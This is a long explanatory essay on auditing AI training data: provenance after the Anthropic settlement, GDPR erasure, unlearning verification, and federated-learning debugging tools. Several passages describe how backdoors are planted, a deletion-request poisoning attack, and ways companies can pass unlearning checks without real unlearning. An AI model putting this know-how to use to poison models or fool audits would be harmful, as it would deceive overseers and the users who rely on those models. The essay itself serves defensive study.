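Suppose someone altered a dose in a first-aid manual before uploading it to a pirate site, and one of Anthropic's research models now gives that dose. The catalogue could show that the manual was in PiLiMi, and the record of training mixes might show that the model trained on that part of the collection. If Anthropic had also bought the manual, engineers could open the scan and see that the publisher had printed the correct dose.

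The developers would then have good reason to suspect the pirated file, but they could not prove that it contained the error. The wrong dose might have come from a website, or the model might have made it up. Influence analysis would not help much, because the only version they could analyse has the right dose. A fingerprint of the pirated file would let them recognise another copy if they found one. In OpenAI's case, they could search the recovered dataset for the sentence. If they did not find it, they would still have to consider whether the dataset was incomplete.

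The settlement also created a source list that does not depend on Anthropic. The parties had to list the 482,460 works with their titles, authors, publishers and registration numbers, and the settlement administrator runs a searchable database of them. Anyone can look there first to find out whether Anthropic downloaded a particular book. The list omits books that did not meet the settlement's conditions, such as those whose owners never registered the copyright, and it does not record which models, if any, trained on each book.

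Source records can also help people sue. Martínez-Olguín's order notes that the metadata and the books' ISBNs made it possible to match works with their copyright registrations, which helped make a claim on behalf of so many owners manageable. A developer worried only about lawsuits might therefore prefer to keep neither the books nor a record of them.

Eran Kahana, a lawyer interviewed by Andrews, argues the opposite. If a court orders a company to remove certain data and the company cannot separate them from the rest, it may have to destroy the whole model. Good records might let the company give up less.

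### The authors' case for destruction

Mary Rasenberger, the head of the Authors Guild, told Andrews that Anthropic has to delete the files "so they're not mistakenly used again". Her concern is reasonable, since according to Alsup's ruling, hundreds of engineers could copy books from the library, and there were no internal controls on access or use. Rasenberger also objects in principle to letting a company keep what it took, which she compares to telling a burglar, "Oh just keep it and pay me." She hopes that mandatory deletion will push developers towards agreements that set out how they may use authors' work and for how long. Martínez-Olguín counted the destruction among the benefits the lawyers had won for authors.

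Edward Lee, a law professor at Santa Clara University, warned Andrews that pressure to destroy training data quickly could backfire. Some technologies, such as plagiarism checkers, need to keep copies. Authors might also find it harder to prove that a company had misused their work if the dataset had been deleted.

The two lawsuits give some support to Lee's second point. Because Anthropic had kept its library, an expert for the authors suing it could count the pirated copies of each of their books. The authors suing OpenAI had to wait while the company looked for the datasets, and they still dispute whether they have received everything.

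Rasenberger and Lee are mostly discussing deletion at different times. Anthropic's duty to destroy the files began only after the authors had gathered their evidence and secured a settlement. Lee is concerned about deletion soon after training, when authors may not yet know that a company has used their books.

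## How does deleting individual records affect later checks?

Anthropic's settlement requires it to destroy whole collections of books, but under the GDPR's right to erasure, a developer may have to find and remove just one person's record. Nearly all of the training data remains after such a deletion, so a general audit works about as well as before, but an engineer will have trouble with any check that needs the deleted record.

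Suppose the foxglove advice came from a gardening forum, where a woman wrote under her own name that foxglove tea helps her sleep. A developer trained a model on her post. She now makes a valid request for the developer to erase the post.

### One post, several copies

An engineer can find the original post by its address and delete it. Companies usually overwrite backups on a schedule instead of editing them, so a copy of the post may remain in a backup for a while. If the developer restores a backup that still contains the post, it has to delete the post again, which it can do only if it kept a list of what it had deleted.

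The datasets made from the post are harder to clean. If another site had copied the post, the software that removes duplicates may have kept that copy and dropped the original, so a search for the original web address would find nothing. The developer may also have had a model write practice questions and answers based on the post. These might contain neither the woman's name nor her wording, and only a log of the processing steps would connect them to her.

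Deleting all these files does not change the trained model. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* says that when a user deletes a chat on one of its consumer products, the company removes it from storage within 30 days and won't use it to train future models. But if the user had allowed training, the chat remains part of any model already trained on it and any training run already in progress.

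The remaining dataset therefore no longer matches the model. If someone deletes the 9 from the one-parameter model's data of 1, 2 and 9, the model still gives 4, but the mean of the remaining data is 1.5. An auditor would find two valid records that don't explain the 4. Similarly, an engineer who searched the remaining text for foxglove tea might find nothing and wrongly conclude that the model's output about it didn't come from the training data.

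Deleting one post hardly affects the statistics of a large dataset. However, people probably ask to remove posts they regret, such as bad advice, more often than posts they are happy with.

### Retraining without the record

Exact unlearning produces a model that could have come from training without the deleted record. The simplest method is to delete the record and retrain from scratch on the remaining data. Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, consider this infeasible for large models. Retraining also requires the developer to still have the remaining data, so a developer that discarded its whole training set to protect privacy can't use this method to honour an erasure request.

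SISA, a method that requires less computation, divides the data into separate parts called shards. The developer trains one model on each shard and combines the models' answers, for example by majority vote. Each record affects only one model, so the developer has to retrain only that model to delete the record.

If training on all the data costs $1 million and the cost is proportional to the amount of data, each of 20 shards costs $50,000. One erasure request then costs $50,000 instead of $1 million. The saving shrinks when the developer handles several requests together, because they usually fall in different shards. With $r$ requests spread at random, the average number of shards to retrain is

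$$20\left(1-\left(\tfrac{19}{20}\right)^r\right)$$

| Requests handled together | Shards to retrain, on average | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $50,000 |
| 5 | 4.5 | $226,000 |
| 20 | 12.8 | $642,000 |
| 100 | 19.9 | $994,000 |

Saving checkpoints while training each shard further reduces the computation needed for retraining, since the developer can restart from the last checkpoint made before the record was used. The main drawback of sharding is lower accuracy, which would be a serious problem for a language model, because each of the 20 models is trained on only 5% of the data.

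Sharding does make faults easier to trace. If only one of the 20 models recommends foxglove tea, engineers can check that model's shard, 5% of the data, before the rest.

### Approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning changes the existing parameters without repeating the training. One method uses the influence formula to estimate how far removing the record would move the parameters, then moves them by that amount. Deleting the 9 from the model fitted to 1, 2 and 9 this way gives 2.33 instead of the correct 1.5, so a third of the 9's effect remains. Other methods train the model to do worse on the record, then train it on other data to restore the performance it lost elsewhere.

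Both approaches require the record, so a developer that deletes its last stored copy before starting work on the model makes that work much harder.

Some approximate methods come with a mathematical guarantee, called certified unlearning. Let $U$ be the unlearned model, $R$ a model retrained without the record, and $H$ any set of possible models. The guarantee is that

$$\Pr(U\in H)\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr(R\in H)+\delta$$

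and that the same holds with $U$ and $R$ swapped. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more thorough unlearning, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is negligible, no result is more than about 11% likelier with one procedure than with the other. If $\varepsilon$ is 1, some results could be 2.7 times as likely. The version that Lin and colleagues use assumes a loss with a single lowest point, and large neural networks don't have one.

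### Can anyone check that it worked?

*SMS* (2025) defines what a verification method $V$ has to do. Given the original model $M$ and the data $D$, it should return 1, meaning that the model used the data. Given the unlearned model $U(M)$ and the same data, it should return 0:

$$V(M,D)=1,\qquad V(U(M),D)=0$$

$D$ appears in both tests, so whoever runs them needs the data that the developer was supposed to delete. The first test also needs the original model, which still carries the data's influence.

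The 2025 survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* divides the methods into tests of a model's behaviour and tests of its parameters. In the foxglove case, a behavioural test might ask the model for a tea that helps with sleep. The model may no longer suggest foxglove only because the developer trained it to avoid the question, or it may still suggest foxglove after perfect unlearning because 50 other pages could contain the same mistake.

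Parameters are no easier to interpret. Training involves random choices, so two retraining runs that both leave out the deleted record can produce different parameters, and the auditor has no correct set to compare them with. Removing a record can also leave the parameters unchanged, as it would for the model fitted to 4, 4 and 4.

Huang, Li and Li (2021), in *EMA*, tested a method on a problem very like the pneumonia company's. Their auditor can question the model but can't see its weights or training set. The auditor does have the data in question, some similar "calibration" data and the algorithm used for training. The check works as follows:

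1. The auditor trains a separate model on part of the calibration data. Its answers on images it has and hasn't seen provide cut-offs for three measures: whether the answer is correct, how much probability the model gives the right answer, and how concentrated its probabilities are.
2. The auditor runs the questioned images through the company's model and marks an image as remembered if it passes any of the cut-offs.
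3. A statistical test compares these marks with the result expected if the model remembered every image. If the difference is large enough, the auditor concludes that the model does not remember the dataset.

Huang and colleagues trained a model on 4,000 chest X-rays to recognise pneumonia. The method correctly identified all five batches of 800 X-rays as used in training and two other batches as unused, even when 40% of the calibration images were noisy.

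This result is more useful to a hospital that wants to withdraw 800 X-rays than to a single patient. Huang and colleagues note that the best methods of the time were only about 70% accurate on individual examples, so they combined results from many examples. Their experiments also compared data used to train a model with data that was not, and none of the models had gone through unlearning.

EMA relies on a model's answers, and Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, found that a company can make those answers pass a check while the model's internal representation of the data stays the same. They propose looking inside the model instead. Their method runs the deleted examples through the original and unlearned models and measures four things:

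- which internal units become active
- how far each example's representation has moved
- whether its nearest neighbours have changed
- whether it still sits close to similar examples

The verifier does the same with an equal number of examples that the developer kept. It accepts the unlearning only if at least two of the measures changed more for the deleted examples than chance would explain. Average accuracy was 98.9% in one group of tests and 94.9% in the other. All the main tests used image classifiers. The tests that removed individual examples removed 10% of the examples at a time, far more than one person's record.

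The method also assumes that the auditor receives genuine internal activity from the models. It requires the deleted examples, the original model and some of the retained data, so a developer that has fully complied with an erasure request can no longer use it.

A developer can meet both aims for a short period. The GDPR normally gives the developer one month to respond to a request, and in that time it could unlearn the post, test the result and then delete its last copy. The woman might also still have the post and be willing to lend it to an auditor. Neither option is much use to an engineer who hears about the foxglove tea two years later. The engineer would not know which post to ask for, and the woman would have no obligation to help.

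### A copy, a fingerprint or a log

| Question | Full copy | Fingerprint | Deletion log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the developer miss a copy in storage? | A search can find exact and altered copies | A search can find exact copies | No, though it may show where staff looked |
| Has the model unlearned the post? | An estimate, usually with the old model's help | No, unless someone supplies the post | No |
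| Did the post cause the foxglove advice? | An estimate | No, unless someone supplies the post | No, but it may show that a post from the forum is missing |
| Could someone read the post again? | Yes | Only by guessing the exact text | Not if the log leaves out the content |

Keeping a full copy would usually defeat the purpose of the request, unless one of the GDPR's exceptions applies.

A fingerprint is safer for a long post than for a short record. A nine-digit phone number has only a billion possible values, and a computer can quickly fingerprint all of them to find the match. The fingerprint of a short record could therefore still reveal personal data.

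A deletion log can contain as little as a code, a source and a date. Even that would have warned the engineer that the training data once held another post from the forum. But the log can be wrong, because the person or software writing it could record a deletion that never took place, or one that left the practice questions in the data.

### Would inspections make companies comply?

Lin and colleagues treat compliance as a game between a regulator and a company. The company chooses how thoroughly to unlearn, measured by $\varepsilon$ in the guarantee above. More thorough unlearning makes its model less accurate. The regulator chooses the number of inspections, $m$, and fines the company if it fails any of them. Neither side sees the other's choice before making its own.

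Leaving out a small correction for false alarms, the chance that the company fails is $1-e^{-m\varepsilon}$. The regulator keeps adding inspections until the next one would cost as much as the extra fines it brings in. If each inspection costs $c$ and the fine is $p$, the best number is

$$m=\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\left(\frac{p\,\varepsilon}{c}\right)$$

With a fine of 20 and a cost of 1, two values that Lin and colleagues use in their simulations, this gives:

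| How thoroughly the company unlearns | Best number of inspections | Chance of a fine |
|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon=0.1$ (thorough) | 6.9 | 50% |
| $\varepsilon=0.5$ | 4.6 | 90% |
| $\varepsilon=1$ (weak) | 3.0 | 95% |

(A fractional number of inspections means the regulator varies the number at random.) In this example, the worse the company behaves, the fewer inspections the regulator needs to catch it.

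When people ask for more of the data to be deleted, unlearning lowers the model's accuracy more, so the company unlearns less thoroughly. The paper's main result is that, as requests increase, the regulator does best by inspecting less often if the fine is high and the share of deleted data is already large, and more often if the fine is low or there are few requests.

Lin and colleagues also find that the regulator always does better overall by announcing the number of inspections in advance. But if the regulator cares enough about saving money and collecting fines, it will announce fewer inspections, and the company will unlearn less thoroughly.

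These results describe incentives under generous assumptions. The company uses approximate unlearning, and the regulator has the strongest possible test and knows the relevant traits of the model and the share of data to be deleted. Inspections are assumed to be independent, but real tests on the same model may repeat the same mistakes. A single failure is enough for a fine, which is harsh for careful companies. In the simulations, the regulator requires $\varepsilon=0.1$ of a company it has caught, yet a company already at that level would be fined half the time in the example above.

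The simulations used a model with only 7,850 parameters that recognises handwritten digits. Lin and colleagues note that China cut back on some data-protection audits in 2025 while it probably faced more deletion requests. This fits the result but is weak evidence for it, since a government can reduce audits for many reasons. The game also leaves out the loss of privacy from keeping deleted records available for the inspections.

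### When a deletion request releases poison

A developer can be attacked through deletion requests even if it removes the data's influence from the model exactly as asked. Researchers have shown that an attacker can place two groups of examples in the training data, one that poisons the model and one that cancels the poison's effect. The model passes its tests, but when the attacker has the developer delete the second group, the poison takes effect.

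Suppose the model that estimates a mean trains on eight genuine examples, all equal to 4, and an attacker adds a 10 and a −2. The mean is still 4. If the developer erases the −2 and retrains, the mean of the remaining nine numbers is about 4.67. Exact unlearning doesn't prevent this, because the error comes from retraining correctly on data that still includes the 10. If the developer only deletes the −2 from storage, the current model's estimate stays at 4, but the next model trained on the remaining data will be wrong.

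To notice the change, the developer would need to test the model on the same inputs before and after each round of unlearning. These tests would catch a general shift like this one but could easily miss a backdoor. Keeping the earlier model would allow new comparisons later, though that model is still influenced by everything the developer has since erased.

Finding the cause is a little easier, because the attacker has to leave the poison in the dataset. A log that gives each contributor a code could let an engineer look up what else came from the person who requested the deletion, without keeping any of the erased text. An attacker who used separate accounts for the poison and the deleted records would be harder to catch, but a cluster of deletion requests just before the model changed would still be a reason to investigate. Without any records of the deletions, the engineer might find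 the poison but not know why it had been harmless earlier.

### How long do developers keep conversations?

Most deletions of chatbot conversations happen without an erasure request. The developer sets the schedule for routine deletion and can change it or make exceptions for safety. A valid erasure request requires the developer to look for one person's data wherever it may be.

According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company normally deletes business customers' API inputs and outputs within 30 days. If its software flags a conversation as breaking the rules, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven. Anthropic could therefore know for up to five years that its software had flagged a conversation, but be unable to read the text to check whether the flag was correct. Consumer chats that users have allowed Anthropic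 to train on can stay in its training pipelines for up to five years, with identifying details removed.

Some businesses had agreements under which Anthropic kept none of their data. In June 2026, it began requiring these customers to accept 30 days of retention to use its most capable models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* says the reason is safety, because some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. Only a small group of approved staff could read flagged conversations, and a tamper-proof log recorded each time they did.

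CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic dropped its data retention requirement less than three months after launch, after business customers objected. OpenAI had taken a different approach in August. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes a system, then in testing with early customers, that looks for misuse across related conversations and sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal while keeping its promise not to retain the data. This may work well for the kinds of misuse that OpenAI has thought of, but if OpenAI later learned of a new kind, it would have no old conversations to search for it.

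Dellinger (2026), in *Google to Keep AI Chat Logs for Two Months*, reports that Google will save Gemini chats for around two months, up from 72 hours, even when users have turned their history off. Google described the change as a way to make Gemini safer. If Gemini started recommending foxglove tea, which is poisonous, Google could use these logs to estimate how many people had received the advice.

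## Can data be checked without being seen?

A developer can choose to keep its own chat logs for longer, but it cannot choose to keep X-rays held by a hospital or messages stored on someone's phone. Researchers have therefore tried to learn what is in hidden data without opening them. Some methods generate artificial examples for engineers to read, and others identify which client caused a fault. There are also methods that prove a client followed a rule or run an agreed check inside protected hardware.

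### Reading invented examples

In 2019, Augenstein and colleagues at Google proposed one way to check training data without seeing it. They listed six jobs for which engineers normally open the data, such as investigating mistakes or identifying unknown words. For each job, the engineer has a rule for picking examples, such as "words outside the model's vocabulary", which a phone can apply without anyone seeing the data. The phones then jointly train a generative model on only the examples they picked, with clipping and noise to protect individuals, and the engineer reads the synthetic examples that model generates.

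The team tried this on the keyboard bug that joins the first two words of a sentence. It used posts by 342,477 users of Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, and treated each user's posts as the data on one phone. With the bug in 10% of sentences, the share of unknown words rose from 6.52% to 7.60%.

The engineer could trace the bug from the output of two generative models. The first generated whole sentences, and unknown words appeared unusually often at the start. The second was trained only on unknown words and generated new ones letter by letter. When the data was clean, its most likely words were programming jargon such as "regex" and "jsfiddle". With the bug, the top two were "i have" and "i am", and seven of the top ten contained a space. A single word shouldn't contain a space, so the engineer could start by checking the software that splits text into words.

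In another test's scenario, a banking app reads handwriting on cheques, and a faulty update makes half of the phones invert light and dark before passing the image to the app's model. The team trained one image generator on users for whom the app worked well and another on users for whom it worked badly. The generators produced crude characters, but comparing the two sets made the inversion obvious. However, only ten users took part in each round, so the team had to use far too little noise to protect their privacy. It calculated that 1,000 users per round, from a population of two million, would allow proper protection at the same image quality.

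The method did much worse when the keyboard bug affected only 1% of sentences. None of the top 20 invented words contained a space, probably because joined words made up less than 2% of all unknown words, compared with about 14% in the 10% test. In the 10% test, "i have" had a probability of 0.8%. Scaled down in proportion, that would be about 0.1% in the 1% test, below the word in twentieth place. An engineer who read only the top of the list would miss the bug, but one who already suspected stray spaces could generate 10,000 words, search them for spaces and probably find more than a hundred.

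Poison can be thousands of times rarer than that, as in the 2025 study where 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor. A generator trained on such data might never produce the trigger, and an engineer who saw it once among thousands of odd phrases would have no reason to pick it out.

The privacy protection also makes poisoned data harder to find. If all the poison came from one user, strong differential privacy would make the generator's output almost the same as it would have been without that user. The guarantee in the keyboard test was loose. With $\varepsilon$ at 9.22, one person's data could in theory make some outputs about 10,000 times as likely. A stricter setting would protect ordinary users better but would also make a lone poisoner harder to detect.

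Augenstein and colleagues say that finding faults that affect little data is still an unsolved problem. Their tests covered mistakes, unknown words and badly served users, but not the other three jobs. They expected labelling by hand to need much more realistic examples than their models could produce. Today's generative models are far better, which may remove that obstacle, but rare examples would still be rare. Each new generator trained on the same people also weakens their privacy protection, so an engineer can't keep training new ones until a fault appears.

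### Apple's synthetic messages

Apple uses synthetic text in a different way. In *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy*, Apple says it does not train its foundation models on users' private data or interactions. It therefore needs another way to learn how people use its AI features.

Apple writes synthetic messages, and people's devices compare them with real ones, according to MacRumors' *Here's How Apple is Working to Improve Apple Intelligence* (2025). The real messages stay on the device. Techyes' *Apple improve ai models differential privacy* reports that Apple planned to use the synthetic samples that devices pick most often to improve features such as email summaries. In a statement quoted in TipRanks' *apple to analyze user info to bolster ai features*, Apple explained that its methods for studying short prompts don't work on whole emails.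 MacStories reported that Genmoji, which makes custom emoji, was the only Apple AI feature using differential privacy when the company announced the plan, and that Apple intended to extend it to writing and image tools. Only people who have agreed to share device analytics take part.

A simple textbook scheme shows what this kind of counting can and can't detect. Suppose a server asks 100,000 phones whether a synthetic message resembles their owners' emails. Each phone sends its real answer half the time and a random yes or no otherwise, so nobody can be sure what any one reply means. If a share $t$ of the real answers is yes, the expected share of yes replies is

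$$0.25+0.5\,t$$

The server can solve this for $t$, with a typical error of about 0.3 percentage points. With that error, it would easily detect a topic that 5% of people write about but could not detect one that only 20 people write about.

The bigger problem for an audit is that a developer learns only about the messages it thought to write. If nobody at the company writes a synthetic message that recommends foxglove tea, no phone can pick it. The method is good for measuring how common a suspected pattern is, but poor at finding one that nobody suspects.

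### Which client caused the fault?

Developers that receive each client's update can also compare the clients. Gill, Anwar and Gulzar (2023), in *FedDebug*, describe a tool modelled on debuggers for ordinary code. The server saves every client's model in every round, along with figures the clients report, such as training loss. An engineer who notices trouble in round 20 can step back through a simulation of the earlier rounds while the real training continues. Once the engineer reaches the round where the trouble began, FedDebug identifies a likely faulty client. The engineer can then remove that client, recompute the round's average without it, and restart training from there. Restarting works only if the other clients are still available to train, which is much more likely for hospitals than for phones.

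To find the suspect, FedDebug creates images of random noise and runs them through each client's model. Nobody needs to know the right answer, because the tool only compares which internal units, or neurons, become active. It leaves out each client in turn and counts the active neurons that all the others have in common. Here is a small example with four hospitals:

| Hospital | Active neurons |
|---|---|
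| A | 1, 2, 3, 5 |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 6 |
| C | 1, 2, 3, 7 |
| D | 1, 4, 8 |

The remaining hospitals have three neurons in common when D is left out, but only neuron 1 when any other hospital is left out, so FedDebug flags D.

In tests with one faulty client among 10, 30 or 50, FedDebug identified it every time. These were easy cases, because every label in the faulty client's data was wrong. When only 40% of the labels were wrong, accuracy fell to 87.5% on one type of network and about 58% on another. With two to seven faulty clients, accuracy averaged 90.3% but dropped to 50% in the worst setup. With two faulty clients among 400, it was 75%. Saving all the models added very little time to each training round.

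FedDebug always flags a client as faulty, even when none is, so an engineer needs another reason to suspect a fault. The flagged client might also be a hospital with sound data but unusual patients. In FedDebug's own tests, clients had different amounts of data but a random mix of categories. *TraceFL* (Gill, Anwar and Gulzar, 2023) tested it with an uneven mix, and its average accuracy on images fell to 32%. On two medical datasets, in the most uneven setting, it never found the faulty client.

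### Tracing an answer to a client

TraceFL starts from one of the model's answers and estimates how much each client contributed to it. This is possible because federated averaging is a simple sum. Take one neuron in the shared model. If client $k$'s version of the neuron has weights $w_k$, client $k$ counts for a share $p_k$ of the average, and the neuron's input is $h$, then

$$w\cdot h=\sum_k p_k\,(w_k\cdot h)$$

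Suppose a shared model averages two hospitals' models equally, and their weights for a neuron with a single input are 0.9 and 0.1. The shared model's weight is then 0.5. If the input is 2, the total is 1.0, of which 0.9 comes from the first hospital and 0.1 from the second. TraceFL multiplies each contribution by a gradient that measures how much the neuron affected the answer. It then adds up each hospital's results across the network, counting later layers more heavily, and ranks the hospitals by their totals.

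TraceFL averaged about 99% accuracy in tests with up to 1,000 clients, usually with ten taking part in each round, and took a few seconds per answer. These tests were lenient, though, because an answer counted as correct if the client TraceFL ranked highest had examples of the right category, and several clients might have had some. In a harder test, one client in ten had the wrong labels for a category, and TraceFL had to identify which client had caused the resulting mistakes. It scored between 94% and 100%.

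TraceFL works only on models that sort inputs into categories. *ProToken* (Gill, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to language models. It substitutes each client's version of selected layers near the end of the model, measures how much that version supports each token of an answer, and adds up the scores.

To test ProToken, the researchers needed answers whose origin they knew, so they planted a backdoor. Two of six clients learned to respond to an odd trigger phrase with a fixed refusal. ProToken correctly identified one of the two 98.6% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. In a larger test, 25 of 55 clients had the backdoor, and ProToken scored 92% on one model and 95% on another, compared with 45% for guessing. The largest model in these tests had 1 billion parameters.

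A planted refusal is much more distinctive than most of what a model learns. If a federated chatbot recommends foxglove tea, the advice might come from several clients, or from pretraining before any of them joined. The ProToken results don't show how well the method would trace advice like this.

Waris Gill, who worked on all three tools, discusses their limits in a Virginia Tech doctoral thesis, *Interpretability and Debugging for Distributed Privacy Preserving Machine Learning* (2025). According to Gill, the tools identify clients but not the training examples responsible. Nobody has yet tested whether malicious clients could design updates to evade the tools. TraceFL still worked under one form of differential privacy, but all three tools need testing under a wider range of settings. ProToken has also not been tested on adapters, which clients trained in most recent poisoning experiments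 on language models.

All three tools need each client's own model, so they can't work on the sums that secure aggregation produces. Old faults are also hard to trace. If a hospital introduces an error in round 10, every hospital starts round 50 with a model that already contains it. Comparing the models from round 50 probably won't show where the error came from, so the developer would need the models from round 10. An X-ray model with 25 million parameters takes up about 100 megabytes, so saving 100 rounds from ten hospitals would need about 100 gigabytes. That much storage is affordable, but the saved models can reveal something about patients if they leak.

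A hospital's name is still very useful to the pneumonia company. Suppose the model classifies an X-ray as showing pneumonia and a laboratory test later rules it out. If TraceFL ranks three of the seven less strict hospitals highest, the company can phone their radiology departments and ask how they label suspected cases. A keyboard developer that traced a mistake to one phone would have no suitable person to ask.

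### Proving that an update follows a rule

PoCoFL, the system that George and colleagues propose, has the participants agree on rules before training and prove in each round that they followed them. With the simplest rule, a round works like this:

1. Each hospital trains the shared model on its own data, which produces an update.
2. It publishes a commitment to the data and the update. A commitment resembles a fingerprint, but the hospital mixes in a secret random number, so nobody can uncover a short record by trying every possibility. The hospital can't change the data afterwards without breaking the match.
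3. It creates a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else about the data behind it. Here the statement is that the updated model performs well enough on the committed data, and that the hospital has reported the right number of examples.
4. The server checks each proof, rejects duplicates and messages from other rounds, and averages the updates that pass.
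5. The server proves that it counted every recorded update exactly once, with the right weight.

An auditor with the recorded messages can repeat the checks later without seeing any patient data.

In symbols, hospital $i$ has data $D_i$ with $n_i$ examples and sends the update $u_i$. If $\theta_t$ is the current model and $\tau$ is the agreed limit on the loss, the hospital proves that

$$L(\theta_t+u_i,\,D_i)\le\tau$$

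and the server proves that it calculated

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\sum_i\frac{n_i}{N}\,u_i$$

where $N$ is the total number of examples behind the updates that passed.

This rule makes it harder for a client to gain weight by lying about the size of its dataset. A client with 100 examples can't simply claim to have 10,000. But the rule doesn't require the examples to be different, so the client could commit to 100 copies of each one.

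George and colleagues measured the cost of four rules on a cloud server with 32 virtual processors, using five clients:

| Rule | Time for a client's proof | Time for the server's proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model performs well enough on the client's data | 80 seconds | 121 seconds | 0.9 seconds per client |
| Learning a new task doesn't damage earlier ones too much | 542 seconds | 569 seconds | 3.9 seconds per client |
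| A client's personalised model meets an agreed objective | 640 seconds | 524 seconds | 3.9 seconds per client |
| An encrypted update is within a size limit | 2.5 seconds | 31 seconds | 7.3 seconds for a saved round |

(The last row uses a different kind of proof, and its times include encryption and the server's calculations.)

Checking the proofs is quick, which suits a regulator, but producing them is slow. The times for the first three rules come from a very small test, in which the model recognised handwritten digits and each client's proof covered only two or four images of 28 by 28 pixels. If the time for the simplest rule grew in proportion to the number of images, a hospital with 4,000 of them would need about 22 hours per round. Chest X-rays are also far larger than the test images. George and colleagues think the method could be made more efficient, for example by reusing commitments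 and removing repeated inputs, but it is still far from covering a hospital's whole archive.

Hiding updates also limits what can be proved about the data. With the simplest rule, the server sees every hospital's update, so it could still try to work out what the training data contained. The version that encrypts updates proves only that they are small enough.

The rule did help against a crude attack. In two of 100 rounds, 20% of clients sent a model that answered "0" to every image. The final model's accuracy was 49.4% when the server enforced the rule and 33.1% when it didn't. The researchers applied the rule directly in this test, without generating proofs. This attack is easy to catch because a model that always answers "0" does badly on almost anyone's data, but a model with a backdoor would probably pass because it does well on ordinary examples.

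George and colleagues acknowledge that the committed data may still not be genuine or representative. A hospital could commit to a public set of X-rays, or to its easiest cases, and still prove that the model performs well on them. The simplest rule doesn't show that the hospital trained on the data it committed to. It also wouldn't reveal the two labelling rules in the pneumonia example.

Someone would have to look at the X-rays to find problems like these. The commitment would confirm that the files an inspector sees are the ones the hospital used.

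### Running an audit inside protected hardware

A trusted execution environment, whose operator cannot read the data inside it, could do part of that looking. The company and the hospitals could use one as follows:

1. They agree on an audit program, and each hospital has an expert read the code.
2. The hardware loads the program and produces a signed statement of the program's fingerprint. The signature depends on a secret key inside the chip.
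3. Each hospital checks the signature and the fingerprint. Only then does it send its encrypted X-rays and the key to decrypt them.
4. The program decrypts the X-rays inside the hardware, runs the audit and releases only the agreed result.

Suppose each hospital sends 50 X-rays that its doctors labelled "pneumonia", together with the laboratory results. The program counts the cases the laboratory did not confirm. It might find between 12 and 18 at each of the seven less strict hospitals and none at the other three. Those ten counts would be enough for the company to detect the labelling problem without anyone there seeing an X-ray.

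But somebody had to think of comparing the labels with the laboratory results. A radiologist reading the same X-rays might notice something nobody had asked about, such as a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on every image of a very ill patient. The parties could put an AI model inside the hardware and ask it to describe anything odd. This would come closer to a human inspection, but the description could reveal details about patients, so the hospitals would want to restrict its contents.

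The hospitals would have to trust several things:

- The manufacturer has kept its signing keys safe and built the chip correctly.
- Nobody can read the data by attacking the hardware. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to do this on real chips, and an operator with physical access is in a good position to try.
- The audit program does what its authors intended, with no mistake that lets private data out.
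- The results of several audits don't reveal too much together. If the program counts 12 unconfirmed cases among 50 patients and then 11 after one patient is removed, the company has learned that patient's laboratory result.

Adding noise to the results would deal with the last problem but would also make rare faults harder to see. The company has to trust that the hospitals send genuine data, since the hardware can't distinguish a real X-ray from an invented one. Lawyers would also have to decide whether sending encrypted records to such a machine counts as giving another party access to them.

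Gboard's newer training system runs in production on this kind of hardware, which shows that parts of this approach already work at scale. The system trains models rather than auditing data, but an audit program could run the same way if Google approved one and published it before phones uploaded their data.

Protected hardware is the most promising of these methods for a training-data audit, because the program can work on the real examples. The other methods are more useful for narrower questions:

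| Method | Training-data audit | Provenance tracing | Poisoning detection | Influence analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented examples from a private model | Common faults only | No | Unlikely if the poison is rare | No |
| Counting which synthetic messages phones pick | Only patterns that someone thought to write | No | Only a suspected pattern that many people share | No |
| FedDebug | No, but it gives the developer a client to ask | To a client | Finds a client whose model is clearly different | No |
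| TraceFL and ProToken | No, but they give the developer a client to ask | From an answer to a client | Can name a client once someone has seen the bad answer | Scores clients, not documents |
| PoCoFL | Only what the agreed rule measures | Links an update to committed data, but not to their original source | Crude attacks only | No |
| Protected hardware | Yes, for questions written into the program | Yes, if the data come with source records | As good as the search that the program runs | Possible in principle, if the hardware has enough computing power |

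## What could be kept for audit, and who should hold it?

Protected hardware can run an audit only on data that somebody still has. Hospitals keep X-rays for years because doctors need them, but a developer rarely has a similar reason to keep an old web page or a licensed article. For an engineer to investigate a fault two years after training, someone has to decide much earlier what to keep, for how long and where.

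### What do regulators allow?

CNIL, France's data-protection authority, advises in *Taking data protection into account in data collection and management* (2024) that developers should in principle delete personal data once their engineers no longer need them for everyday development. They may keep some for maintenance, and the guidance lists audits and measuring bias as possible reasons. Longer storage may be justified if, for example, a fault could seriously harm people, and if documentation or statistics about the data would not serve the same purpose.

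The ten hospitals in the pneumonia example could probably meet this test, though a company that recommends films would find it harder. A wrong diagnosis can harm a patient, and ordinary statistics, such as the number of patients by age, would not show that hospitals label X-rays by different rules.

The developer should store the data separately from its other training data, let only authorised staff access it, and hide people's identities where it can, for instance by blurring images. It might keep the data for a few months, or for several years if the risk to people is low, but it can't extend that period forever by starting one maintenance phase after another. The checklist in CNIL's *Development of AI Systems* (2026) also calls for a written explanation of why the developer needs the data, a log of who accesses it, and a plan for automatic deletion.

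This advice concerns compliance with the GDPR, and a court could disagree with it. It doesn't settle any copyright question or require anyone to keep anything. Where the source data are too sensitive to store easily, or raise intellectual-property problems, CNIL even suggests deleting them and keeping only extracted features, such as measurements of texture in an image. An engineer could then notice an unusual texture but couldn't look at the image to see what it was.

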